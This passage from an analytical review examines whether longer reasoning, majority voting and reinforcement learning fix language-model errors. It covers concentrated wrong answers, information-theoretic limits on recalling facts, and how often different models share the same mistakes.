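| AMC, 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
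| GPQA-Diamond, 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. However, the averages with and without reasoning cover different problems, because the model makes fewer errors when it reasons. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such problems, and in all nine, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning, by a median of 0.124.

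The individual differences are uncertain. Only three of the nine matched comparisons have a confidence interval that excludes zero, and the large jump for the 32B model on AMC is based on very few problems. The evidence is that the differences consistently point in the same direction, and it comes from two sets of weights in one family. The pattern is less consistent when four models from two other families are added. On MATH-500, all four reasoning models in the study, counting the two Qwen3 models with reasoning on, had a higher index than all four non-reasoning models. On each multiple-choice set, however, two of the sixteen pairings went the other way. These models also differ in many ways besides reasoning.

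The index counts only wrong attempts, so it can rise even if the habitual error becomes no more common. Suppose that without reasoning, model C gives the correct answer, 57, once in eight attempts, 42 three times, and four other wrong answers once each. The index is 6/42, or about 0.14. With reasoning, the model answers 57 five times and 42 three times, and the index rises to 1. Reasoning has removed the scattered errors, but the model still answers 42 just as often. Althoubi's result fits this account as well as it fits the stronger claim that reasoning draws a model towards its habitual answer.

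A related figure has the same weakness. The 8B model produced 339 different answers on MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without, but a model that is right more often gives fewer different answers anyway. The matched comparison is therefore better evidence. The multiple-choice results also help, because the options are the same in both modes and a fixed preference for one of them, such as B, could not by itself explain the difference.

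### Fewer failures, and a cost to voting that did not appear

The other half of the table supports the first view at least as strongly. The share of problems that the model mostly failed fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%, a 2.7-fold drop. None of the confidence intervals here is compatible with no change. On AIME, the 32B model mostly failed 79% of problems without reasoning and 14% with it. Testing it only without reasoning would have made dozens of removable failures look permanent.

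On AIME, though, reasoning mainly removed errors that varied between attempts. Without reasoning, two wrong answers from the 32B model to the same problem matched only about 10% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, where 61% to 65% matched without reasoning, problems failed on most attempts became only 1.4 times rarer with it. This contrast fits the idea that concentrated errors are harder to remove, but can't establish it. Two wrong answers picked at random from GPQA's three wrong options would match a third of the time, and GPQA also requires scientific knowledge that reasoning may not supply.

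Althoubi also expected the concentration to make voting less effective, but could not confirm this. On MATH-500, going from one attempt to a vote of eight removed a quarter of the errors for both the four reasoning models and the four non-reasoning models. The reasoning models gained less accuracy, an average of 1.1 percentage points compared with 3.5, but they were already right on about 95% of problems and had less room to improve. On the other four sets, voting removed 16% of errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the rest, the opposite of the prediction.

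A more careful test uses only problems where some attempts, but fewer than half, are right. The vote still picked the right answer on 9.8% of such problems for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning ones. The difference is in the predicted direction and appeared within both Qwen3 pairs, but chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.10). Reasoning models were right so often that few problems were left for testing the prediction.

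Confidence did not help identify a wrong consensus. Althoubi tried weighting votes by confidence in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none beat a plain vote. In the 8B model, a high probability for the words of the final answer was correlated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. This is consistent with the idea that the reasoning trace has already committed the model to an answer, but the result comes from a single statistical fit, and the 32B model did not show the reversal.

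The comparison doesn't settle this view's central claim. Althoubi measured how concentrated the errors are, but not whether the most common wrong answer with reasoning is the one the model preferred without it. Even if it is, the preference could come from pretraining, post-training or wording that would mislead almost anyone. A comparison within one family also can't show that successive generations prefer the same wrong answer.

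Switching reasoning on also does not show what happens as effort grows. Althoubi cites a 2025 experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, who forced reasoning models to continue past their normal stopping point. Accuracy fell, but the answers became more varied. They should have become less varied if reasoning simply moved a model closer to one habitual answer.

### Errors in every sample

Some errors remain no matter how many sampled answers are put to a majority vote. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if fifteen random samples all give the same wrong answer as the model's single most likely response, even if the wording differs. They counted such errors on trivia and school-science questions in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but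 self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so.

Self-consistent errors are systematic, and they are hard to detect from a model's answers alone. One common detector flags a question when the model's sampled answers disagree in meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, it rated a randomly chosen error that varied across samples as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer 88% of the time. For self-consistent errors, it did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

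Fifteen identical answers don't prove that a model can't produce the right one. A model with an 18% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would still miss the right answer in all fifteen about 5% of the time. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely words even likelier. A 70–30 split between two possible next words becomes roughly 84–16. Some of the self-consistent errors they found might therefore vary at a higher temperature.

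The study also provides little evidence about long reasoning, since it tested ordinary instruction-trained models on short factual questions. Wrong entries in the answer key could also produce a constant number of errors at every size. But a second model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions concerned, so wrong entries are unlikely to explain most of the errors. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training as causes, but do not settle the question.

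### Votes that backfire

In an August 2026 study, Bahuguna measured how often voting lowers accuracy. He compared the expected accuracy of one attempt with that of a vote over 64 attempts on each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. On the 151 questions he had reserved for the test, the share exceeded his preset threshold of 33% for both models.

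Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The two findings are compatible because most losses are small. If a model is right on 10% of attempts at a question, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most ten points. If the right answer is the most common one, at 40% of attempts, voting can raise accuracy by up to sixty points. The average can therefore rise even when voting lowers accuracy on more questions than it raises.

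The percentages are also less surprising than they seem. Voting usually lowers accuracy on a question when the model's most frequent answer is wrong. If a model's preferences among four options were arbitrary, its most frequent answer would be wrong on three-quarters of the questions. Llama-3-8B is close to this, with 27% accuracy where guessing gives 25%. The study therefore shows that voting amplifies a weak model's preferences, but not that those preferences are strong habits or would persist with more reasoning. Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models but could not evaluate any of them within his budget. Althoubi's table gives some idea of what he might have found. Qwen3-8B was usually wrong on 47% of the same questions with reasoning off and 34% with it on.

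Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, report a much larger loss on a different task. Their models graded worked solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. Some solutions took an unusual but valid route, for instance by doubling both sides first. On the unusual solutions, GPT-OSS 20B judged the final answer correctly in 76.3% of cases. With a vote over seven samples, that fell to 32.0%, and its accuracy in judging whether all the steps were valid fell from 54.1% to 31.1%.

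Mazdarani and Toxtli suggest that the model had learned to expect a familiar form of solution, and that voting made this wrong expectation more stable. With a single judgement, GPT-OSS 20B already rejected 76% of the unusual solutions that were entirely correct, which points to such an expectation. Voting is a doubtful explanation for the further drop, because the sampling method changed too. The single judgement used the model's most likely word at every step, while the voters used random sampling at a temperature of 0.3. At such a low temperature, a vote should mostly agree with the single judgement.

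The voted results also conflict with each other. On correct but unusual solutions, the vote found no faulty step 96% of the time, yet it accepted the steps as valid only 19% of the time. A problem in how the models formatted their replies, or in how the experiment combined them, could have caused part of the loss. Another result fits the view better. After Mazdarani and Toxtli trained Qwen3-14B on both usual and unusual solutions, voting raised its accuracy in finding the first faulty step in unusual ones from 45% to 82%. Voting can therefore help once training has changed what the model tends to answer, although it brought no comparable gain for the other two models after further training.

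### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If reasoning only brings out answers that the weights already make likely, it matters how much training can change which answers are likely. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards reasoning traces that the model wrote. Researchers still disagree about whether this mostly makes some of the model's existing traces more common or can give it abilities that its base model, the version before post-training, lacked. Althoubi's comparison can't settle this, because the weights had been through the same post-training in both modes.

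Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with very many attempts the base models caught up and then solved more problems at least once. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models more reliable on problems they could already solve, while narrowing the range of problems they could solve at all.

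A made-up example with two questions shows how both curves can come from one round of training. The base model answers each question correctly on 1% of attempts, so its coverage with 256 attempts is 92% on both. Training raises accuracy to 90% on the first question and lowers it to 0.01% on the second. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but coverage with 256 attempts becomes 100% on the first question and 2.5% on the second, an average of 51%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who makes one attempt per question, but it rarely finds the second answer even in 256 attempts, which the base model usually does.

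One reply is that coverage overstates the base model's ability. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the correct answer on 64% of problems. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also sound, and the trained models still outperformed the base models. Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that its base model failed in every attempt.

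Althoubi, Saha and colleagues (2026) add support for the claim that training narrows what a model tries. They found that reinforcement learning makes a model's continuations at the branch points of its reasoning less varied in meaning, not just in style. They compared two kinds of reasoning training and kept only correct traces, so their result doesn't show that wrong answers become more alike. It also doesn't rule out new abilities, since a model could learn to solve new problems and still try fewer approaches to each.

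Whether training can correct the repeated 42 depends mainly on how often the base model reaches 57. If 57 appears in 1% of its traces, a training run that draws a thousand traces for the problem will have about ten to reward, and the model can learn to stop answering 42. If 57 appears once in a million traces, the run will almost certainly have none to reward. Training can then remove the error only if the model learns the missing step from rewards on other problems, and the two sides disagree about that kind of gain.

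## The view that it depends on what the model lacks

A third view holds that whether more reasoning removes an error depends on what the model lacks. Reasoning can draw conclusions from the model's weights and the prompt, but it adds no new observations of the world. More reasoning may therefore reach the right answer if that answer follows from the weights and the prompt. Otherwise, it can only produce a guess or the same mistake.

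A model may have everything it needs to answer a question but fail to compute a necessary step or weigh a condition in the prompt. To say which day comes 100 days after a Tuesday, it has to work out that 100 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. In the car wash question, the model fails to weigh a condition. Similarly, it might recommend the 9:10 train to someone travelling on a Sunday, although the timetable in the prompt shows that this train doesn't run on Sundays.

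In other cases, the model lacks the information it needs. A fact may be missing from the weights or wrong in them, for instance because a museum changed its closing day after the model was trained. The model may also have failed to read a detail in an image. If it mistakes a 7 on a photographed electricity meter for a 1, it will get the bill wrong even if its arithmetic is correct. The view predicts that more reasoning helps with steps the model hasn't computed and often with conditions it has overlooked, but does little about wrong facts or details it hasn't read. Gains on logic puzzles already support the prediction about steps, so tests on facts and images would be more informative.

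### Why reasoning can't supply a missing fact

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, turn the argument into a theorem. They consider facts that follow from nothing else, such as a stranger's birthday. Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes while it works on the question, and R its final answer. The model produces T from the question and its weights alone, and R depends only on the question and T. Information about A can therefore be lost along the way but not gained:

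I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M).

Here I(A; R) is the mutual information between A and R, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. All three terms are conditional on the question. The limit applies both to one very long trace and to a vote over a thousand short ones.

A standard result called Fano's inequality converts this into a limit on accuracy. If there are m equally likely answers, then

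P(R is wrong) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m.

For a birthday, m is 365. If the weights contain no information about the birthday, I(A; M) is zero, and the inequality implies that the model will be wrong at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons. The inequality is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time.

The theorem sets no such limit for the word problem whose answer is 57. That answer follows from the wording, so the model lacks only the computation needed to derive it. Zhao and colleagues call such cases compute-limited, and they call cases like the birthday information-limited. The theorem doesn't determine how much information a real model holds about a given fact, so that has to be measured in experiments.

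### Longer reasoning on factual questions

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without tools and at several lengths of reasoning. For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort, but its score almost didn't change. Two Gemini 2.5 models scored over six points higher on one set when their limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because they often couldn't finish within 256. Raising the limit to 2,048 did not improve their scores further.

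Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. The prompt told most of the models to answer only if they were sure, and many attempted more questions when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong rose by 25 percentage points. At lower effort, it had declined to answer 95% of the questions it newly got wrong. In one trace, it moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" after inventing supporting details.

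On questions with hard-to-find answers, GPT-5 mini's accuracy with a search tool improved from 41.2% to 53.0% as reasoning effort rose. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and raised its share of wrong answers by more than ten points. The view predicts this contrast. However, a model at higher effort may also run more searches, so the gain may come as much from extra evidence as from extra reasoning.

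Reasoning can still help a model recall a fact that it has stored but can't produce immediately. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they switched reasoning off and gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. The fact counted as stored if the model completed the passage correctly, or answered a question placed at its end, on more than half of its attempts. They then asked four separate questions about the fact without the passage, once with reasoning off and once with it on. In each case, the model had to answer every question correctly on more than half of its attempts.

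The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. In models trained to reason, switching reasoning on recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not recalled, but only 5% to 20% of those that were not stored.

Part of this difference may come from the pass mark. A model needs only a slight improvement to pass on a stored fact that it already recalls on half of its attempts, but it may start near zero on a fact it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues report similar findings with other pass marks, but any pass mark has this effect. Also, the tested facts come from Wikipedia, which developers probably use heavily in training, so models may have stored far fewer facts from obscure sources.

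*Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers two explanations for why reasoning helps with such simple questions. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation, regardless of their content. Writing down related facts also makes the right answer easier to retrieve. Accuracy also improved when the researchers favoured traces without false statements, which suggests that invented details can cause recall errors.

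These findings are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues. Calderon and colleagues compared no reasoning with a model's default amount, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly compared shorter traces with longer ones. It seems that some reasoning helps a model retrieve many stored facts and that further reasoning then adds little. How much a model retrieves may also depend on its training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised its recall by just over one point on two sets of trivia questions, and that reinforcement learning can train models to search their memory better.

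### Outdated and corrected facts

A model may also have learned a wrong version of a fact. Official corrections are useful for studying this because both versions are on record. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, examined errors that the European Union corrected after publishing a law. For example, one French text gave the minimum period for keeping certain records as one year, and the correction changed it to two. Gracia could check 2,082 such corrections against a public dataset of legal texts used to train models, and the dataset still had the erroneous wording in 1,989 cases.

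Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious errors of this kind, without giving them any documents. The models committed to one version in 127 of their 295 answers, and 57 of those (45%) gave the erroneous version. Random guessing between the two versions would produce a similar share of errors, so the result doesn't show that the models had learned them.

The models did equally poorly when they saw both versions side by side, choosing the corrected one 53% of the time. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second. When Gracia added dates and labelled one passage as the correction, those four chose it at least 99% of the time. The label makes the answer almost obvious, but the result shows that the models lacked one piece of information and could use it once they had it.

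Gracia did not vary reasoning effort, and an AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers with little human checking. A legal language model trained on a collection that includes the dataset was no more likely than its base model to prefer the incorrect wording. The study therefore doesn't establish that the dataset caused the wrong answers.

In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) found more direct signs of outdated knowledge. The benchmark has 142 questions on Australian medical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds and for whom. In July 2026, ten models gave 571 wrong answers, and Epstein could classify only 153 of them, about a quarter. Of those 153, 66% stated an Australian rule that a newer one had replaced, 22% stated another country's rule, and 12% matched no rule at all.

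Most errors disappeared when the models had access to the rules. With web search, all ten models improved, reaching between 84% and 95%. In a larger test with 28 models, Epstein asked the questions again with the text of the relevant rule attached. Of 765 answers that were wrong without the rule, 684 became right with it. One question was about a recently changed vaccine recommendation. Without the rule, all 28 models got it wrong, and 25 of them gave the earlier Australian recommendation. All 28 answered correctly when the text was attached.

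Some of the attached texts contained part of the answer word for word, so the test partly measures reading. Epstein also didn't specify an effort setting for any model. The results show what would correct the errors, but longer reasoning might have corrected some of them too.

### Details that a model doesn't read from an image

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) presented 85 visual questions that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as following one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per question. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 answered two questions correctly (2.4%), the same number as when it was given no image. At its highest reasoning setting, it answered nine correctly (10.6%), at nearly a hundred times the cost per question. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did no better at a higher effort setting that cost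 31 times as much.

The mistakes suggest that the models had trouble reading the images. When they had to list the points or crossings along a path, they usually went wrong within the first two moves, long before they could have run out of steps. On two tasks that asked which panels differed, GPT-5.5 missed 73% of the differences with reasoning off. At medium effort and above, it missed all of them because it nearly always answered that there were none. These two tasks included only ten images, but the result fits the view that reasoning can lead a model to settle on a habitual answer.

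Using code helped more than reasoning did. Agents that could write code to measure the image solved between 25% and 51% of the questions, so the images contained information that the models had failed to use. It is unclear where the models lost it. A model converts an image into a fixed sequence of tokens before it starts to reason. Reasoning cannot recover a detail that is missing from those tokens, though better reasoning might recover one that is present but hard to use.

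*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported that more reasoning effort helped one model on image questions and hurt another. Each question shows seven images from inside a simulated apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin with hanging pendulums. The model has to infer which external controls changed at each of six steps, and its answer counts only if all six are right. On the same 200 questions, moving from low to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from 15.5% to 8.0%.

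Lin and colleagues suggest that extra effort can lead a model to use more details of an image without reading them correctly. Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on an apparatus with driven pendulums, but fell from 70% to 50% on one where patterns of light reveal stress in a material. Each apparatus had only ten questions, so the fall was a difference of two correct answers. Gemini's overall decline could also be due simply to the initial token limit. The limit was the same at both settings, so longer traces were more likely to reach it, although a follow-up request could then complete the answer.

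Another experiment in *CaveBench* doesn't fit neatly into the four deficits. Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 9,000 simulated episodes, and its six-step accuracy rose from 0.5% to 20.0%. The test images and instructions didn't change, so one thing the model had lacked was practice in relating such images to their causes.

### Estimates under uncertainty

Some questions call for judgement because a model can neither recall the answer nor derive it exactly. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (April 2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues put 400 such questions to nine reasoning models, for example what percentage of people from Germany are extremely conscientious. They calculated the true values from survey and labour-market data and chose figures that don't appear verbatim in published sources. They tested low, medium and high reasoning effort where the models supported these settings.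 The table gives the median error for five of the models, as a percentage of the true value.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.6% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1% | 24.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6% | 39.0% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 88.8% | 82.7% | 77.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the effort level, and results across all the reasoning models showed no significant trend with effort. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception, with a large gain between low and medium effort. These comparisons are somewhat rough because the number of questions that models declined varied with the setting.

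The errors also had a consistent direction. On questions about Americans' health, the median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. Each model gave a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges did so only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting.

In a preliminary test, web search made the estimates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro significantly worse. Search helped with Australian medical rules, which are published, but unpublished statistics are much harder to look up. Outside evidence helps only if it is relevant to the question and the model uses it well.

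Reasoning effort can matter much more when a model gathers its own data. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that run experiments, Claude Fable 5.2 gave numerical ranges on 38 tasks. Its score was 12 times worse at low effort than at its default setting, and 2.9 times better at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not show the same improvement with more reasoning, so access to evidence was not enough for every model.

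### Where the categories overlap

Reasoning can expose a wrong fact that contradicts other things a model knows. In another of Gracia's examples, an Italian text refers to companies with an average headcount equal to 500, and the correction changes this to above 500. A rule for companies with exactly 500 employees makes little sense, so a model that considered the rule's purpose could suspect a mistake. It would have no similar clue that a period of one year should be two.

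The theorem of Zhao and colleagues rules out such clues because it assumes that every fact is independent of all others. Real facts are connected, so the boundary between missing information and missing reasoning is not sharp. But noticing a contradiction doesn't always resolve it. If a model recalls that a general won a battle in 1571 and died in 1560, it can infer that something is wrong, but not which date to change.

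Calderon and colleagues' results roughly indicate how often reasoning makes up for a fact that a model has not stored. The recovery rate of 5% to 20% includes successful inferences, lucky guesses and facts that the storage test missed, so the rate for inference alone is probably lower. However, each of their questions concerned a single fact, and a richer question might offer more clues.

The view also doesn't easily explain why more reasoning effort would reduce accuracy when nothing is missing. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested models on stories that contain all the information needed to work out what one character believes that another believes. On the set with the most deeply nested beliefs, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort to 69.3% at its highest.

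Unfinished traces may explain part of this. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. The errors of another model, DeepSeek-R1, cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where that limit would cut off a trace. Qwen3-8B improved from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, which would make sense if many of its earlier traces had ended without an answer.

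### Classifying an error in advance

The view becomes circular if researchers decide what a model lacked only after seeing whether more reasoning helped. They can then say that the model lacked a step whenever the error disappears and a fact whenever it remains. To test the view, they have to classify each error before they vary the amount of reasoning, using evidence that doesn't depend on the outcome.

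One way to find out what a model lacks is to supply a single item, keep the effort level fixed, and see whether the answer changes. The item could be an intermediate result, a reminder of a condition, a fact, or a correct description of the image. Epstein did this with medical rules. Ideally the item would not state the answer, though some of Epstein's texts did. Researchers would also need to test an irrelevant item of similar length as a control, and to run several attempts with and without each item.

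Someone also has to check the answer key independently. On a question about rheumatic fever, Epstein's original key relied on a 2017 review that a 2020 guideline had superseded, so 19 of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current rule. A classification based on that key would have counted those models as lacking a fact they knew.

Calderon and colleagues come closest to meeting these requirements, because they tested which facts a model had stored while reasoning was off, then measured what reasoning recovered. Zhang and colleagues varied effort but did not test separately whether a model had read the detail each question depended on. Lin and colleagues identified types of error by comparing the models' explanations with the correct answers. This method can suggest what went wrong, but it doesn't predict which errors more effort will fix. Support for the view is therefore strongest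 for simple facts. For images, researchers would still have to establish what a model has read before raising its effort.

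## What an identical wrong answer is evidence of

The three views predict what more reasoning will do to an error whose source is known. A user who sees models A, B and C all answer 42 doesn't know the source. The match suggests that the models have something in common, but it is weaker evidence if such matches often occur anyway.

### How much a match is worth

A match is evidence for a common cause only to the extent that a common cause makes it more probable. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

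LR = P(same wrong answer | common cause) / P(same wrong answer | no common cause).

The odds of a common cause after the match are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If a user first thought a common cause was as likely as not, a ratio of 3 makes the odds 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

Take two models that have both answered a question wrongly. If nothing links their errors, the chance that their wrong answers match is

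Σ q_a²,

where q_a is the share of wrong answers, among unrelated models, that fall on the particular answer a. The collision index measures much the same thing for repeated attempts by one model.

Suppose a question has four options and the three wrong ones are equally attractive. Two unrelated models that both answer wrongly will pick the same option one time in three, or 3 × (1/3)². A match is therefore at most 3 times as likely when the models share a cause of error as when they don't. With three models, the chance that all of them match by coincidence falls to one in nine, and the ratio can reach 9. But wrong options are rarely equally attractive. If one draws 80% of the wrong answers and the other two draw 10% each, two unrelated models that both answer wrongly match 66% of the time, and the ratio is at most about 1.5.

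An identical wrong answer to an open numerical question is strong evidence only if no single wrong answer is common. If all 999 possible wrong answers to an AIME problem were equally likely, two unrelated models that were both wrong would match about once in a thousand times, and the ratio could approach 1,000. But suppose 60% of the wrong answers to the invented word problem are 42, all from skipping the same sentence, and the rest are scattered. Two unrelated models that are both wrong would then match about 36% of the time, and the ratio would be at most 2.8, lower than the maximum for a four-option question with equally attractive wrong options.

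An identical wrong answer, such as 42, can be strong evidence against unrelated mistakes. But it may not help identify the common cause, because shared training, misleading wording and a wrong answer key could all produce the same match.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced a similar problem. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a vote among the programs decides the output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the method to 1978. According to the blog, language models have made extra versions cheap enough for people to try it again. The method is appealing because, if failures are independent, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand should both fail on only one in a million.

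In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They ran 27 such programs on a million test cases each. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual programs were extremely reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than expected. The experiment's conclusion, as quoted on the blog of the embedded-systems writer Ganssle, rejects independence at the 99% confidence level for the one problem studied. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply.

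A theory of such failures already existed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled how prone programmers are to introduce faults that make separate programs fail together. The key idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains it, is that some inputs are more difficult than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Then

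P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(two versions both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between them. Unless every input is equally difficult, joint failures are more common than independence predicts.

For example, suppose each version fails on 10% of the hardest 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest, so each fails on one input in a thousand. Two versions both fail on 0.01 × 0.1², or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the rate expected if failures were independent. This can happen even if the programmers did not have the same teacher or copy from each other.

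Pooling easy and hard questions makes errors look correlated, both across one model's repeated attempts and between two unconnected models. If two such models are each right 95% of the time on four-fifths of a test's questions and 30% of the time on the rest, the correlation between their errors is 0.46. Someone who didn't know the questions varied in difficulty could easily mistake this for a sign of shared training.

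Failing on the same question is still not the same as giving the same wrong answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, combines the two in a formula for the chance that all M models in a panel agree on one wrong answer:

s^M × E[(1 − p)^M].

Here p is the chance that a model gets a particular question right, which varies between questions, and s is the chance that a model that errs gives the common wrong answer. The first factor is how much the wrong answers concentrate on one mistake, and the second is the effect of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. A habit from shared training would raise s, but so would a misleading sentence in the question, so fitting this formula to a panel can't distinguish these two causes.

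### How often models make the same mistake

Across developers, models choose the same wrong option much more often than they would by guessing evenly among the wrong options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

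These averages are a better baseline than uniform guessing for testing whether two models have a special connection. If ordinary pairs match on 60% of their joint errors, one more match has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, in favor of a connection.

Many matches can be much stronger evidence than one. On Helm, two Llama models, one of them a version of the other that can also read images, matched on 97% of their joint errors. If an ordinary pair has a 60% chance of matching on each of 20 joint errors, it matches on all of them about once in 27,000 tries. A pair with a 97% chance does so about half the time. The likelihood ratio is then around 15,000, provided that the questions are independent and weren't chosen because the models matched on them. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of their joint errors, which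 made up about 22% of the test. They knew of no public statement that the two models are directly related, but chance is very unlikely to explain that many matches.

When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

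Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. It compares how often two models agree, c_obs, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, c_exp:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on four-option questions,

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3.

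The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second, agreement on a wrong one. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on about 65% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of its single choice.

An older measure counted two models as agreeing whenever both were right or both were wrong, so two models that were always wrong in different ways would have counted as perfectly consistent. The new measure treats different wrong answers as disagreement. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, grouped into five levels of accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity still rose with accuracy.

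They also found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause of the trend. This finding addresses overall difficulty, but not whether a particular wrong option attracts many models. Their estimate of chance agreement assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, so an option that misleads most models raises κ whatever the reason. Tieman and Markou's stricter measure removes more of this effect by subtracting how strongly other models favour a wrong answer.

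A model can favor one answer option even without seeing a question. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, gave GPT-4o nine questions about short passages but withheld the passages. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When Bradley also removed the questions and left only the answer options, the model kept its preference on one of the three. If models give the same wrong answer on such an item, the match may have little to do with how they understood the question.

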